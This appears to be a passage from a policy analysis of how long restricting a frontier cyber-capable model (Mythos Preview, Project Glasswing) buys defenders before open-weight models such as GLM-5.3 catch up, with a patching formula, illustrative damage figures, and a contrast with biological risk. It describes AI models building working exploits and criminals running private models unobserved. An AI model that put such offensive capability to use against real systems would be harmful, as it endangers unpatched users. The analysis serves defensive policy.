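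The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy. Criminals need help with many ordinary steps, such as moving through a network after the break-in, and a model they run privately can help with all of them without anyone observing. If Saxe is right, restricting the one model that writes the best exploits removes only a small part of the danger.

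Still, attackers who relied on freely available models probably had no substitute for Mythos Preview in the hardest kind of work, since GLM-5.2 failed every task in Anthropic's second test. The claim that attackers lack the capability therefore holds fairly well for sophisticated exploits but rather poorly for cybercrime in general.

### What Glasswing found and what maintainers fixed

Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That figure does not measure how many of the flaws maintainers have fixed. A discovery protects people only after someone confirms that the flaw is real, the software's maintainers write and test a fix, and the people who run the software install it.

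Finding 10,000 flaws in a few months suggests that discovery is no longer the slow part. An open-source project with two volunteers can't deal with hundreds of reports at once, however good the reports are. Until the fixes are ready, the reports are also hazardous data, because a thief who had them would not need a powerful model to find the flaws.

Releasing a fix starts another, shorter race, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. In April, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase over the following months. Such attacks could become cheap. In one of Anthropic's experiments, GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, combined a recently disclosed Chrome flaw with another known flaw into a working exploit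 in eight hours, using 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40.

The benefit of each fix also depends on whether attackers would have found that flaw. Suppose critical software contains 100,000 flaws that a model like Mythos could find. If attackers find them at random, fixing 10,000 removes only about a tenth of the flaws they would have found. The real share is probably higher, because similar models tend to find similar flaws and both attackers and defenders look first at the most widely used programs. But nobody knows how many flaws there are, and an attacker may need only one that the defenders missed.

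There is good evidence that defenders used the delay, but much less evidence of how far it reduced the danger. In *a year to fix security*, the programmer jyn, who is alarmed by GLM-5.3-Flash, writes that Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak have "done a lot of good". That seems a fair judgement of the effort, but it isn't a measurement of the result.

### How much defenders can fix in four months

Suppose defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every h months, and the lead time is L months. The share of flaws that remain when attackers get the capability is

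R = 2^(−L/h)

If defenders have a four-month lead and fix half of the remaining flaws every two months, 25% of the flaws remain when the lead ends. If the developer gives the model to so few defenders that fixing half takes four months, 50% remain. Of 10,000 flaws, attackers would then find 5,000 still open rather than 2,500.

| Lead time | Half fixed every two months | Half fixed every four months |
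|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 50% remain | 71% remain |
| 4 months | 25% | 50% |
| 7 months | 9% | 30% |
| 10 months | 3% | 18% |

Narrow access can be safer because fewer holders and users mean fewer chances of a leak. But under the formula, wider access that doubles the speed of fixing leaves fewer flaws open unless it also cuts the lead time by more than half. A developer that expects a competitor to publish in four months anyway should therefore be quite willing to admit more defenders, provided they speed up the fixing. If overworked maintainers are the bottleneck, paying them may help more than giving another 100 companies access.

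The calculation is optimistic in some respects. Defenders fix the easy flaws first, programmers keep adding new ones, and some machines never get updates. A hospital scanner may run the same software for ten years. But defenders keep fixing flaws after the lead time ends, and they can use the open-weight model too. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems.

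Restricting access is worthwhile only while the damage it prevents exceeds the benefits that legitimate users lose. Suppose unrestricted access would let attackers do $100 million of damage a month before any flaws are fixed, and would bring legitimate users $25 million of benefits a month. Suppose also that the damage is proportional to the number of flaws that remain. If half of the remaining flaws are fixed every two months, the monthly damage prevented falls to $25 million after four months. If fixing half takes four months, it falls to that level after eight.

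These figures are invented, and the real ones are very uncertain, but the example shows why slow defenders benefit more from a long delay and why they may not get one. Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview for as long as it liked, but it had no control over when Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

### Few known attacks with GLM-5.3

Nathan Lambert has objected that few serious attacks had been tied to GLM-5.3. If the spread of such a model were as dangerous as Anthropic suggests, we might expect to see the damage by now.

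This counts against predictions of an immediate disaster. It is weaker evidence about the longer run, because the weights have been public only since the end of August and criminals need time to build a new tool into their work. Victims often discover a break-in months after it happened. Even then, investigators may be unable to tell whether a model wrote the malicious code, or which one, and Z.ai gets no logs from a copy running on the attacker's own machine. The shortage of attributed attacks is therefore consistent with few attacks, but also with many that nobody traced.

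CrowdStrike's later report on hackers using DeepSeek's model shows that attackers use Chinese models, but not that they need the best ones. DeepSeek's models scored below GLM-5.2 in AISI's tests, and one of them, V4.1 Flash, scored zero in Anthropic's second test. If such models are good enough for real attacks, there is more reason to hurry with defences and less reason to restrict only the most capable models.

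Companies that sell closed models have been more worried. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. He has the same kind of commercial interest as Anthropic.

### Adaptation instead of restriction

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments should not rely mainly on keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. As training gets cheaper, more people can reach a given capability, so stopping them all would require increasingly intrusive control over computing and research. Toner would rather use the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to make society harder to hurt.

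The buffer is close to what Pilz and colleagues call a critical period and what AISI calls preparation time. In cybersecurity, adapting mostly means doing familiar things sooner: installing updates automatically, replacing software that nobody maintains, separating important systems from the rest of a network, and keeping backups that an intruder can't reach. These measures also help against attackers who don't use AI, and they keep working after the restricted capability becomes public.

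A column in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It urges governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk, by putting less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing their own and companies' systems.

This argument is more persuasive against a permanent restriction than a temporary one, because adaptation takes time and a restriction can provide some. Toner's buffer would be shorter if the first developer published its weights on the day it finished training. Restriction and adaptation compete mainly for money and political attention. An official who spends a year on a licensing system that gains two months could perhaps have protected more people by helping hospitals replace old equipment.

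Organizations adapt at very different speeds. A browser maker can send a fix to most of its users within days, while a water company may need years to replace a control system. For the water company, a seven-month lead is almost as inadequate as a four-month one. It would do better to plan for attackers having such models for most of its equipment's life.

### Why biology is different

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that biological harm, unlike a cyberattack, requires laboratory work. A dangerous biological model that became public today would therefore probably not cause a disaster tomorrow, and that work adds some time to whatever lead the restriction provides.

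The same need makes the start of the lead time hard to recognise. Testers can check in an afternoon whether an exploit works. To learn whether a model would help a novice make a virus, they would have to watch novices work in a laboratory for weeks with a harmless substitute. SecureBio expects models to give increasing help with finding, designing, obtaining or modifying pathogens, without crossing a single clear threshold. Scores on its Bio Capabilities Index, which combines several tests of skills such as troubleshooting experiments, have risen clearly from one generation of models to the next. But there is no good way yet to show that a model with a higher score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory.

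Defences against pathogens also take much longer to put in place than software updates, which can install automatically. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days, but mass vaccination began only in December 2020. Even if CEPI met its goal of developing a vaccine in 100 days, a pandemic virus could spread around the world first. Better ventilation and stocks of good masks work against many pathogens and can be prepared in advance, but putting them in most buildings would take years.

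If such measures halved the world's vulnerability every two years, 89% of it would remain after a four-month lead. Reducing it to 25% would take four years. Pilz and colleagues add that biotechnology may greatly favour attackers, so even defenders with better models could struggle to keep up.

This weakens the argument that a short delay gives defenders time to prepare. But a delay still has the simpler benefit of keeping the model from attackers for a while. Suppose a freely available model would add a 1% chance of a deliberate pandemic each month. Four months without it would avoid a chance of about 4%, which could justify a very burdensome restriction even if nobody used the time to prepare. In cybersecurity, a month of access usually does less damage, and the damage is easier to repair, so more of the value of a delay comes from what defenders do with it.

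The cyber estimates are also weak evidence of how long a biological restriction would last. AISI warns against extending its results to other capabilities. General chatbots may show a similar lag in biology, but many specialised biological models come from university groups that publish the weights straight away, which leaves no lead time. Even for chatbots, there may be lead time only if the first developer to reach a dangerous capability notices it and holds the model back. SecureBio calls Glasswing an ad hoc success because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly, and wants independent evaluators to have access to frontier models before the same situation arises in biology.
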